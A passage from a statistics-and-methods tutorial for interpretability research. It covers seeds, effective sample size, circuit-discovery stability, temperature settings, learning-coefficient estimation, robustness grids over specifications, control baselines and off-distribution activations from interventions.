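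This works only if she resamples independent units. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) used 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of models to measure how often compression changes a model's top choice of next token. Many copies came from the same model and used the same text, so Felicio computed the intervals over the 54 combinations of model and text. Treating all 802 copies as independent could have made the intervals up to √(802/54) ≈ 3.9 times too narrow.

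Prompts from a shared template raise the same issue. If the effects of two prompts from one template have a correlation of ρ, and each template supplies m prompts, the effective sample size is

n effective = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 500 prompts from 15 templates and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is about 118. Adding more prompts from the same templates can't raise it above 15/0.1 = 150. The analyst needs more templates to narrow the interval further, and her bootstrap should resample whole templates.

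### Random seeds

A seed can determine which prompts the analyst draws, how a probe starts training, what noise corrupts an input or which tokens a model generates. It helps to vary these separately, because more prompts reduce only the first kind of randomness. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the variance of an average over S seeds and the same n prompts is approximately

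σ²/S + s²/n.

With one seed, 10,000 prompts, and a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 across seeds and s = 1 across prompts, the standard error is about 0.10. An interval of two standard errors should therefore be ±0.20, but it would be only ±0.02 if it were based on the variation across prompts alone.

Two seeds can reveal a large problem but give a very imprecise estimate of its size. For normally distributed results, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to 32 times the value calculated from two seeds. With ten seeds, the range is 0.7 to 1.8 times.

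*CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds steering vectors from circuits, drew its example prompts with two different seeds. The Jaccard index between the resulting circuits' connections was 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors were more alike, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. They also reduced the behaviours by similar amounts, with standard deviations of 0.011 and 0.003, though these are based on only two runs. Each vector averages over many features, so swapping some connections changes it little. A claim about the vector may therefore hold even if a claim about particular connections doesn't.

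Researchers can use a pilot study to choose the number of seeds. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) ran an image generator with 1,000 seeds, repeatedly drew subsets of k seeds, and looked for the smallest k at which the average curve varied little across subsets and matched the curves at larger k. Using more than 100 seeds gave stable curves for few additional concepts, so the remaining experiments used 100.

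### Circuits under resampling

In an ICML 2026 paper, Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped circuit discovery in GPT-2 small and in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, the year task and subject-verb agreement. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets, used EAP-IG to find a circuit in each, and averaged the Jaccard index over pairs of circuits. They also tried newly generated datasets and, for two tasks, paraphrased prompts.

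| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Year, Llama instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Verb, Llama instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
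| Verb, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| **Reported mean** | **0.561** | **0.790** | **0.799** |

Méloux and colleagues infer that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to rewording. On the five combinations with paraphrases, the gap is even wider, at 0.43 against 0.80. But resampling may not be the cause of this gap. For indirect objects in the instruct model, the circuits' output differed from the full model's on 69% of prompts under the bootstrap, 18% under paraphrasing, and 69% when the researchers used the same method without resampling. The two tests therefore probably also differed in their data or settings.

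They tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index of 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only the verb circuit in GPT-2 small meets this threshold, and it consists of a single connection. The threshold is stricter for smaller circuits, because swapping one connection for another lowers the index to 0.75 in a circuit of seven connections but only to 0.98 in a circuit of 100.

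The same caution applies to the very low overlaps they found when they changed the method in the instruct model. On the indirect object task, changing how scores were estimated gave an index of 0.071 with the reference circuit, or one shared connection out of 14. On the year task, the index was 0.086, or three out of 35. These circuits do differ, but on the indirect object task none matched the full model on more than 31% of prompts. Differences among circuits that mostly fail are weak evidence about whether a working circuit would be stable.

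Part of the instability comes from variation between prompts. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect exactly, by patching it on every prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP, a faster approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging reduces this noise, but when a cut-off decides which connections to keep, a small remaining error can change the circuit. Suppose two connections have true effects of 1.00 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean. Averages over 100 independent prompts for each would put them in the wrong order 36% of the time. If the circuit has room for only one, the choice between them would then depend on the sample. With 10,000 prompts for each, the order would almost never be wrong.

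Instead of reporting a single circuit, an analyst can report how often each connection appears across many circuits. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small by varying several settings. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The seven best-supported connections appeared in more than 80%.

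Méloux and colleagues also corrupted prompts with random noise at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at amplitudes near 0.2, possibly because some runs there find the connections that respond to small disturbances and others find those that respond to large ones. Raising the amplitude, unlike changing the noise seed, changes what the experiment measures, because it tests which components carry the effect of a larger disturbance. The analyst should therefore average over seeds at each amplitude and report the amplitudes separately.

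### An unstable estimate or no unique answer

More data helps if the estimate is unstable, but not if the question has no unique answer. Méloux and colleagues call the second problem non-identifiability, meaning that even infinite data would not single out one circuit. They measured instability, which is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

A better estimator can remove some instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, proposed an alternative to EAP-IG called CEAP. Both methods move from the corrupted input to the clean one in K steps and record the gradient g, the rate at which the score changes with an activation a. They differ in how they weight the gradients:

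EAP-IG = [(a_K − a₀) / K] × Σ gₖ

CEAP = Σ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ).

If an activation moves from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1, with gradients of 1 and 5, EAP-IG weights the gradients equally and gives ½ × (1 + 5) = 3. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moves, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. For each template, Wu and colleagues compared circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, with comparable faithfulness, so some of the instability came from the estimator.

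Wu and colleagues then found a separate circuit for each prompt. For the verb task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none between groups, a pattern that noise alone would not produce. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since the number of possible templates is unlimited. At the least, a circuit averaged over templates depends on the mix of templates, and adding prompts only makes the estimate for that mix more precise. The high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrasing doesn't contradict this, because they averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the verb task.

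Plotting the Jaccard index against sample size helps to show whether circuits from separate samples differ because of noise or because several circuits fit equally well. If noise is the cause, the overlap should approach 1 as the samples grow. If several circuits fit equally well, it may level off below 1. An overlap near 1 still doesn't prove that the circuit is unique, because a search with fixed rules can return the same one of several good circuits every time.

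Changing the estimator can reveal alternative circuits. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found one circuit with 5 connections and another with 20. The two circuits shared only one connection, yet each disagreed with the full model on only 10% or 11% of prompts. Either several circuits do the task about equally well, or this error measure doesn't distinguish between them. Scoring an empty circuit and random circuits of the same sizes would help show which explanation is right.

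*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports much higher stability in image classifiers. Over 40 seeds and 100 image classes, the mean Jaccard index was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. The seed determined the 1,000 random deletion masks used in each run, so this mainly tests the randomness inside the method. Bootstrapping the images would test how much the circuits depend on the data.

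### Three settings called temperature

All three temperatures use the same formula, in which option i has a weight proportional to

exp(scoreᵢ / T).

A low temperature T concentrates the weight on the highest score, and a high temperature spreads it out. The meaning of the limits of T depends on the options.

| Where the temperature applies | The options | T near zero | T near infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
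| Generating text | Possible next tokens | The top token always wins | Every token is equally likely |
| An analysis score | Layers or other items to average | Only the largest item counts | All items count equally |
| Estimating model complexity | Possible values of the model's weights | The sampler stays where the loss is lowest | The sampler ignores the loss |

### Sampling temperature

A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is 7.4 times as likely at temperature 1, 55 times as likely at 0.5 and 2.7 times as likely at 2. At temperature zero, repeated generations are normally identical, so their agreement doesn't show that the result is certain. Ties between the top tokens can still make the output depend on the software. Felicio found that limited numerical precision left the top two tokens exactly tied in a median of 1.16% of steps. At that rate, if ties were independent, about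 90% of 200-token answers would contain at least one.

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded which neurons were most active while the model answered 17 moral questions. At six temperatures from 0 to 0.5, the share of neurons with ethics-related descriptions stayed between 5.7% and 6.0%. The median rank of the first such neuron varied between 8 and 12 with no trend. Dasdan and colleagues say the results can't establish that temperature makes no difference, because they kept only one generation per question at each temperature.

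Some of the stability across temperatures also follows from how neurons are scored. Each neuron's score pools activations from the question and answer tokens, and the question's activations are the same at every temperature. The main analysis used a temperature of 0.5, the highest value tried, so the sweep includes no temperatures above the baseline.

Repeated generations matter most when the analyst compares temperatures on the same prompts. Suppose a model refuses each of 17 prompts half the time at both temperatures. With G generations per prompt, the difference in refusal rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25 / (17G)). With one generation, the standard error is 17 percentage points, so a gap of 30 points could be due to chance. Twenty generations reduce the standard error to 4 points.

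Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked language models to compare countries on traits such as "more interesting culture", repeating each query. They studied the models' answers, not their internals. In Llama-3.3-70B, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 produced significant differences in 8 of 150 tests, close to the 7.5 expected by chance at the 5% level. Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 tests. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least that many about a fifth of the time. Changing the task around the question, for example from a news article to a Reddit post, did so in 22 of 60. Because the same kind of test detected the effect of task so often, the temperature result is evidence against an effect of similar size, although temperature may have a smaller one.

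### Softmax temperature inside a score

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, built a score to predict whether a model's answer is correct. At each token, they measure how far every layer's activation has moved since the previous token, then average over layers. Layers that change the activation more get a larger weight:

weight of layer ℓ ∝ exp(change made by layer ℓ / τ).

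They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. The table shows three of their ten combinations of model and benchmark.

| τ | near 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.725 |
| gpt-oss-20b, science | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.420 |
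| SmolLM3-3B, maths | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.523 | 0.444 | 0.632 | 0.633 |

Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the score is robust to the exact value of τ as long as the weighting remains selective. For most models, though, their sweep hardly tested this. The AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B is identical to four decimal places from the zero limit up to τ = 10, which suggests that one layer already had nearly all the weight. If the top layer's change exceeds the next by 100, the next layer's relative weight at τ = 10 is only e^−10, or about 0.00005, so several values of τ amount to the same setting.

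SmolLM3 responds at much lower values of τ. Its score works at both limits but points in the wrong direction at τ = 10, which an analyst who tried only the limits would have missed. Expressing τ as a multiple of the typical difference between layers would put the models on a common scale and show where the weighting changes.

### The temperature of a complexity estimate

The third kind of temperature comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies how a model's loss changes as its weights move. The local learning coefficient λ measures complexity around the trained weights w\*. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w\* shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero, apart from a logarithmic factor.

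If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight has no effect and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. The coefficient is lower when fewer directions affect the loss.

Large networks have too many weights to measure this volume directly. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, describe the usual estimator, which samples weights w near w\* with probability proportional to

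exp[−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²]

and then computes

λ̂ = nβ × [average L(w) − L(w\*)].

Here L is the loss, n the number of training samples, β the inverse temperature (1/T), and γ the strength of a pull towards w\*. For a single weight with loss w² around w\* = 0, the average loss is 1/(2nβ + γ), so

λ̂ = nβ / (2nβ + γ).

The true value is ½. With γ = 2, the estimate is 0.005 at nβ = 0.01, 0.25 at nβ = 1, and 0.495 at nβ = 100. At high temperature (small nβ), the estimate mostly reflects γ, the strength of the pull that the analyst chose.

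*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing the temperature. Lowering the temperature, which means a larger nβ, makes the estimate more local and less biased, but the sampler moves less and the random error grows. If nβ is too small, the sampler may cross into another basin of the loss, and the estimate is then no longer local.

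Theory suggests setting the inverse temperature β to 1/log n, where n is the number of training samples. But when n is large, this requires very small steps, and the sampler then needs larger batches and longer runs. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) therefore sets nβ = m/log m, where m is the batch size. With a million training samples and batches of 1,024, this lowers nβ from about 72,000 to 148.

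Changing the temperature may alter what the estimate measures. Chen and Murfet argue that the estimator misses patterns in the data that are too weak to affect the gradients much, and they describe the inverse temperature β as a "resolution dial". Estimates at two temperatures can therefore differ and both be correct, so analysts should compare models at the same nβ and report the estimate as a curve over nβ.

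Step size is different because it belongs only to the numerical method. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) varied step size and nβ together on a few training runs and looked for a range where the estimate no longer depended on step size. The final setting was nβ = 30 with eight independent chains. A chain is one run of the sampler. Successive draws within a chain resemble each other, so the chain is the independent unit. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) gives each chain its own data and noise for a related measurement and computes the standard error across chains.

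Papers should also report how many chains failed, since leaving them out without giving their number would be a form of selection. In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which introduced the estimator, some experiments failed because chains "blew up" at the chosen settings. Negative estimates are another warning sign. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the value should be positive at a true local minimum. A negative estimate means that the sampled weights had a lower average loss than w\*, so either training had not reached a minimum or the sampler had left its neighbourhood.

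A temperature sweep can also look stable because the sampler has hardly responded to the loss. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) sampled seven model components at six stages of training, with three radii and five inverse temperatures from 100 to 1,000,000. The chains passed their checks at the two smaller radii and inverse temperatures up to 10,000. Within that range, the estimate rose in proportion to the inverse temperature, as in the one-weight example when nβ is small. The paper attributes this to the sampler still drawing from its starting distribution.

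The paper also compared each estimate with one from a quadratic approximation to the loss. The two differed by the same percentage at every inverse temperature in that range. This is not evidence that the loss has the same shape at several resolutions, because both estimates grew in proportion to the inverse temperature, so the inverse temperature cancelled out of their ratio.

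## Telling a connected stable region from an isolated sign change

Using more prompts and seeds narrows the interval around each result, but the analyst has to test nearby settings to see whether the result depends on the exact ones chosen. If a result holds across a block of neighboring settings, a researcher who had chosen slightly differently would have reached the same conclusion. If it appears or changes sign at only one setting, the analyst should find out what is special about that setting before basing a claim on it.

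### Neighbours, regions and isolated results

Two specifications are neighbours if they differ in only one choice and, when that choice has ordered values, the two values are one step apart. For example, on a grid that tests every fourth layer, specifications that differ only in using layer 12 or layer 16 are neighbours. Zero, mean and resample ablation have no order, so switching between any two of them produces a neighbour.

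Every specification falls into one of three classes:

- **Supported:** the confidence interval lies wholly on the claimed side of zero.
- **Undetermined:** the interval contains zero.
- **Reversed:** the interval lies wholly on the other side.

A stable region is a connected set of specifications that support the claim, so the analyst can get from any member to any other through neighbours that also support it. To find one, she starts from a specification that supports the claim, adds the neighbours that also support it, then adds theirs, until none are left. A result is isolated if it supports or reverses the claim and no neighbouring specification does the same.

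Diagonal cells, which differ in more than one choice, are not neighbours under this definition. Counting them would raise the number of neighbours from 4 to 8 in a two-dimensional grid, and from 10 to 242 with five ordered choices. With 242 neighbours, almost any supported specification would have a supported neighbour. The analyst should fix the rule before seeing the results, because whether a cell counts as isolated can depend on it.

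### A worked grid

In this invented example, an analyst claims that a steering vector makes a behaviour more common. She adds the vector at each combination of five layers and six strengths and measures the change in the share of responses that show the behaviour. The standard error is 0.05 in every cell, so the 95% interval is about ±0.10 and an effect needs to exceed about 0.10 to count as supported. Supported cells are in bold, and the reversal is in italics.

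| | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.03 | *−0.21* |
| Layer 12 | 0.04 | **0.12** | **0.21** | **0.24** | **0.13** | −0.02 |
| Layer 16 | 0.06 | **0.15** | **0.27** | **0.31** | **0.18** | 0.03 |
| Layer 20 | 0.03 | **0.11** | **0.19** | **0.22** | **0.12** | −0.04 |
| Layer 24 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | **0.19** |

Twelve cells form one stable region, which covers layers 12 to 20 at strengths 0.5 to 4. The supported cell at layer 24, strength 8 is isolated, because its two neighbours have effects of 0.02 and −0.04. If diagonal cells counted as neighbours, it would join the region through layer 20, strength 4. The cell at layer 8, strength 8 is a supported reversal, with an interval from about −0.31 to −0.11. The other 16 cells are undetermined, including three with negative estimates, which are sign changes without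 support.

Suppose the baseline is layer 16, strength 1. A one-at-a-time analysis runs only the ten cells in the baseline's row and column. Six support the claim, four are undetermined, and every estimate is positive. The analyst would miss the reversal, which appears only when both layer and strength differ from the baseline.

The two isolated cells are unlikely to be sampling noise. They lie 3.8 and 4.2 standard errors from zero, and if there were no effect anywhere, a grid of 30 independent cells would contain a value at least 3.8 standard errors from zero only about 0.4% of the time. A lone cell at 0.11 would be unremarkable, since about 1.5 of 30 cells with no effect should fall more than 0.10 from zero by chance. Both isolated cells are at strength 8, the edge of the grid, where a vector may be large enough to break the model.

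The reversed cells' position at the edge of the grid also weakens the case for calling them isolated. A corner cell has only two of its four neighbours on the grid, so the analyst never ran the other two. The reversal at layer 8 could be part of a larger reversed region that extends to earlier layers and higher strengths.

### Reading the edge of a region

A supported cell may not differ detectably from an undetermined neighbour. At layer 20, the effect is 0.11 at strength 0.5, which is supported, and 0.03 at strength 0.25, which is undetermined. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.08 has an interval from about −0.06 to 0.22, so the data don't show that the two strengths differ. By contrast, the isolated effect of 0.19 exceeds its neighbour of 0.02 by 0.17, with an interval from about 0.03 to 0.31.

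Noise can also make holes in a region. If the true effect were 0.12 in all 12 of the region's cells, each cell would have a 67% chance of reaching support, and about four of the 12 would be undetermined. An analyst who finds a hole should rerun that cell with more prompts before trying to explain the hole.

The size of a region also depends on the sample size. With four times as many prompts, the standard error would be 0.025, and an effect just under 0.05 would be enough. If the estimates stayed the same, four more cells would join the region, for a total of 16. The analyst should therefore publish the estimates along with the classes.

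The number of cells in a region also depends on the grid's spacing. If the analyst replaced strengths 0.25 and 8 with 0.75 and 1.5, and the effect held at both, the region would grow from 12 of 30 cells to 18 of 30 even though the model's behaviour hadn't changed. It is more informative to say that the result holds from layer 12 to layer 20 and over an eightfold range of strengths.

The steps also need comparable units. If the activation norm were 20 at layer 8 and 80 at layer 24, a strength of 8 would be 40% of the norm at layer 8 but 10% at layer 24. The reversal and the isolated 0.19 would then come from interventions of very different relative size, even though they are in the same column. The analyst should express strength as a fraction of the norm before deciding which cells are neighbours.

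### Counting the decisions that would have to change

A region shows where a result holds, but not how close the baseline is to losing it. Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Minimum Specification Perturbation*, measure this by counting decisions. Their method is for causal claims in statistics, such as the effect of a training programme on earnings, but the definitions apply to any list of specifications. They compute two distances from the baseline:

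- **Distance to lost support:** the fewest decisions the analyst must change before the interval contains zero.
- **Distance to reversal:** the fewest decisions she must change before the interval lies wholly on the other side.

The distance to an outcome is infinite if no specification on the list produces it. In the toy example, the analyst chooses which background variables to control for and whether to use ordinary regression (OLS) or inverse probability weighting (IPW), which reweights people to make the groups comparable. The claim is that the effect is positive.

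| Specification | Background variables | Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Basic | OLS | 100 to 600 |
| Change the variables | Full | OLS | −40 to 200 |
| Change the method | Basic | IPW | 80 to 500 |
| Change both | Full | IPW | −300 to −30 |

Changing the variables is enough to lose support, so the first distance is 1. The reversal takes both changes, so the second is 2.

The analyst needs both numbers because a result can jump from supported to reversed without passing through an interval that contains zero. In a simulation with a weak true effect and 16 specifications, this happened in 81.5% of runs. An analyst who looked only for intervals containing zero would have found none in those runs and might have called the result robust.

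Dang and colleagues then applied the measure to the LaLonde data, which economists often use to test methods for estimating the effect of a job-training programme. The baseline regression, which included basic background variables, estimated an effect on earnings of −$3,807, with an interval from −$4,933 to −$2,654. Eight of 12 specifications supported this negative effect. Switching to the full set of variables changed the estimate to +$879, with an interval from −$280 to $2,077, so changing one decision was enough to remove support for the baseline result, while reversing it required changing three.

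They next expanded the list from 12 specifications to 54 by adding options to the same four decisions. The distance to lost support stayed at 1, but the distance to reversal fell from 3 to 1. One new option added products of the background variables to the full set, and that change alone produced an estimate of +$1,205, with an interval from $37 to $2,418.

Adding specifications to the list can never raise a distance, because the old ones are still on it and just as far from the baseline. A reported distance of 3 therefore means at most 3, unless the list already includes every closer specification. A distance of 1 can't fall if the baseline supports the claim. Short lists can also miss a loss of support entirely. When Dang and colleagues cut the enlarged list down to sets of four specifications, up to 58.3% of the sets showed none at any distance.

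A short distance doesn't establish whether the baseline or the alternative was right. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that if the full set of variables removes a bias, losing support is a correction. They also checked whether adding arbitrary variables would have had the same effect. Adding random variables to the baseline moved the upper end of the interval by at most $31, compared with $4,732 for the real ones.

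### Decisions and steps give different distances

On the worked grid, changing one decision from the baseline of layer 16 and strength 1 can be enough to lose support for the result. Four of the nine specifications that change only the layer or only the strength are undetermined. Reaching the reversal requires changing two decisions.

In this count, a move from strength 1 to 0.25 counts the same as a move from 1 to 0.5. Layers and strengths have an order, so the analyst can also count steps along each scale. By that measure, support is lost two steps away, for example at strength 0.25 or layer 8.

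| From layer 16, strength 1 | To lost support | To reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 1 | 2 |
| Steps along the scales | 2 | 5 |

Counting decisions gives the same two distances for all 12 cells in the region, because each row has an undetermined cell at strength 0.25. Counting steps separates the middle of the region from its edge. The two middle cells, layer 16 at strengths 1 and 2, are two steps from lost support, and the other ten are one step away.

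The distance to lost support is also not very informative about strength. A vector of zero length has no effect, so any list that includes a strength close enough to zero will give a distance of 1. Counting decisions works better for choices without an order, such as the ablation method or the metric. Dang and colleagues use the order of values only in a follow-up, where the analyst searches along the scale for the first value at which support disappears. The number of steps between two settings depends on how fine the grid is, so the analyst should report the actual values as well.

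### Diagnosing a sign change

An analyst who finds that an effect has changed sign can check for the likely causes in order of cost.

1. **Check the interval.** If it contains zero, the data don't support a reversal. If it only just excludes zero, the method used to compute it may matter. In a study of fast-food employment that Dang and colleagues reanalysed, one specification had a lower limit of −0.007 with 300 bootstrap samples and 0.249 with 4,000.
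2. **Refine and extend the grid.** For the reversal at layer 8, the analyst could add strengths 5, 6 and 7, layers 6 and 10, and a strength above 8. A steady decline would point to a reversed region that the coarse grid touched at one corner. If the effect reverses only at exactly layer 8 and strength 8, a bug or an unusual interaction is more likely.
3. **Rerun on fresh data.** The cell attracted attention because it was extreme, so its first estimate is probably exaggerated. The analyst should fix the setting before drawing new prompts.
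4. **Add controls.** If a random vector of the same length lowers the score as much, the reversal comes from disturbing the model, not from the direction under study. An untrained network is a better control for probes and other methods that search for structure.
5. **Look for abnormal activations.** The analyst compares the changed activations, and those in later layers, with the ones that ordinary inputs produce.

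The name of a setting can also leave a further choice unspecified. In another analysis of the job-training data, changing only the method to matching, which pairs each participant with a similar non-participant, removed support for a positive effect. Dang and colleagues traced this to the handling of ties. Of 185 participants, 108 had several equally good matches, and the program always took the first, so it used only 59 of the 260 available non-participants. Sharing the weight among tied matches brought 209 non-participants into the analysis and restored support, with an effect of $1,785 and an interval from $157 to $3,230. A label such as "mean ablation" can likewise leave out details such as which prompts are used to compute the mean.

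### Random directions and untrained networks

A control measures how much of a score the analyst would get without the thing she claims to have found. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) tested explanations of 1,000 features in an image model. To produce each explanation, the researchers steered the model with the feature's direction and had a language model describe the result. As controls, they repeated this with random vectors of the same length and with shuffled versions of the feature directions.

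| Direction | AUROC (0.5 is chance) | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| Real feature | 0.691 | 0.204 |
| Random, same length | 0.439 | 0.149 |
| Shuffled feature | 0.448 | 0.138 |

The real directions did better than the random ones on both measures, but the random directions reached 73% of the real directions' overlap score of 0.204. Without this control, a reader would have attributed the whole score to the features.

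The control should go through the same selection as the original. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches random activations into each attention head, ranks the heads by how well this happens to work, and then patches the best ones together. A control that patched random activations into heads chosen without a search would be too easy to beat.

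Running a method on an untrained network tests whether it finds structure that training did not create. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people, and standard software reported brain areas that responded to social emotions. The paper reproduces the problem in a language model with random weights. Some activations correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the 5% level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations in this example. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but no larger in the trained network than in a random one.

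*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this baseline. It searched for readable features in three trained models and in versions with the same architecture but random weights.

| Model | Trained score | Random-weight score | Features at 0.75 or above with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
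| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

Even the random networks scored above chance, which is 0.50 here. The paper attributes this to similarities between input tokens that the random weights preserve. A trained network's score of 0.65 would therefore be poor evidence of a learned feature, although it is well above chance. The comparison used only one set of random weights per model, so it doesn't show how much the baseline varies.

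An untrained language model is a less useful comparison for steering because it has no coherent behaviour to change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests milder alternatives, such as resetting only one block of layers or using a partly trained version of the model. It also calls the comparison with a random network a low bar. Doing better than a random network rules out one explanation, but several incompatible accounts of the trained network may still fit the data.

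### A sign change caused by noise

A sign change in Zhang and Nanda's 2023 experiments illustrates these checks. Head 0.10 in GPT-2 small appeared to harm the indirect object task when they added random noise to the second occurrence of the repeated name, but not when they replaced that occurrence with the other name. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors.

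Varying the metric would not have exposed the problem. Under noise, the head's effect was negative by probability, by KL divergence and, less strongly, by logit difference. These three neighbouring specifications give the same sign, but they all use the same noise. The result changed only when Zhang and Nanda changed the corruption.

Their rule for detecting a head compares its effect with the average over all heads instead of with zero, so they did not establish a supported reversal in the sense used here. A confidence interval over prompts would have shown whether the effect differed from zero.

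The best evidence came from the model's attention patterns. On clean sentences, head 0.10 attends from the second occurrence of the name to the first, and this pattern largely disappeared under noise. Noise also disrupted the Name Mover Heads. They normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name, and after the swap they gave a similar share to the new right name, but under noise they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

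Zhang and Nanda then restored the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads that the Name Mover Heads normally use. This recovered the whole normalised logit difference after the swap (1.04) but only about half under noise (0.49). If noise had only removed the information about the repeated name, restoring the signal should have worked about as well in both cases. The shortfall suggests that noise also damaged other parts of the mechanism.

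The type of corruption also changed how the effect of patching varied across layers. Earlier research had used noise to locate factual recall, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in", in the early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, patching several adjacent layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak near layer 16, while swapping the sentence's subject produced hardly any. The peak was two to five times as high with noise for every number of layers they tested.

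Every specification in a stable region over the number of layers patched would therefore have used noise. Zhang and Nanda did not call the peak an illusion, and for some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper peak. Later researchers have followed their advice. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of a transformer that finds formulas to fit data, patches with averages or with activations from other inputs instead of zeros or noise.

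### Interventions that push activations off their normal range

Noise can produce activations that ordinary inputs never do, and so can gentler interventions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found this with three common methods: adding a difference of averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace. In each case, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other.

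They constructed a tiny network to show how this can mislead. Each activation has four numbers, three hidden units read it, and the network chooses class A if the sum of their outputs is above zero. The third unit computes

output = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄).

| Activation | Class | Third unit | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | A | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | A | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | 0 | 0 |
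| (0, 0, 1, 1) | B | 0 | 0 |

The average activation for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit then outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The other two units stay at zero, so the decision switches to A entirely because of the third unit, which outputs zero for every natural activation.

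Adding the same vector to the second class B activation also switches the decision, but through the first unit, which does respond to natural class A activations. An analyst who looked only at the decisions would count two successes out of two. She would have to check which units became active to tell the two cases apart.

Some abnormal activations are harmless. If later layers don't use a direction, a change along it can't affect the output, however large the change is. Whether an abnormal activation matters also depends on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't affect the final output can still alter a layer in between. Grant and colleagues have no general test for harmful cases. They recommend measuring how far an intervention moves activations from the natural ones, and repeating the intervention in other contexts, because a change that looks harmless in one context may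 alter behaviour in another.

For steering, the analyst can take these measurements at every strength. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracked how far activations moved in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and the cross-entropy of its text (how improbable the text is). With a fixed vector applied throughout, cross-entropy rose more at higher strengths, consistent with a separate judge's coherence ratings. If an effect changes sign at the strength where the text deteriorates, the analyst should suspect that steering has damaged the model's output before she suspects a mechanism behind the sign change.

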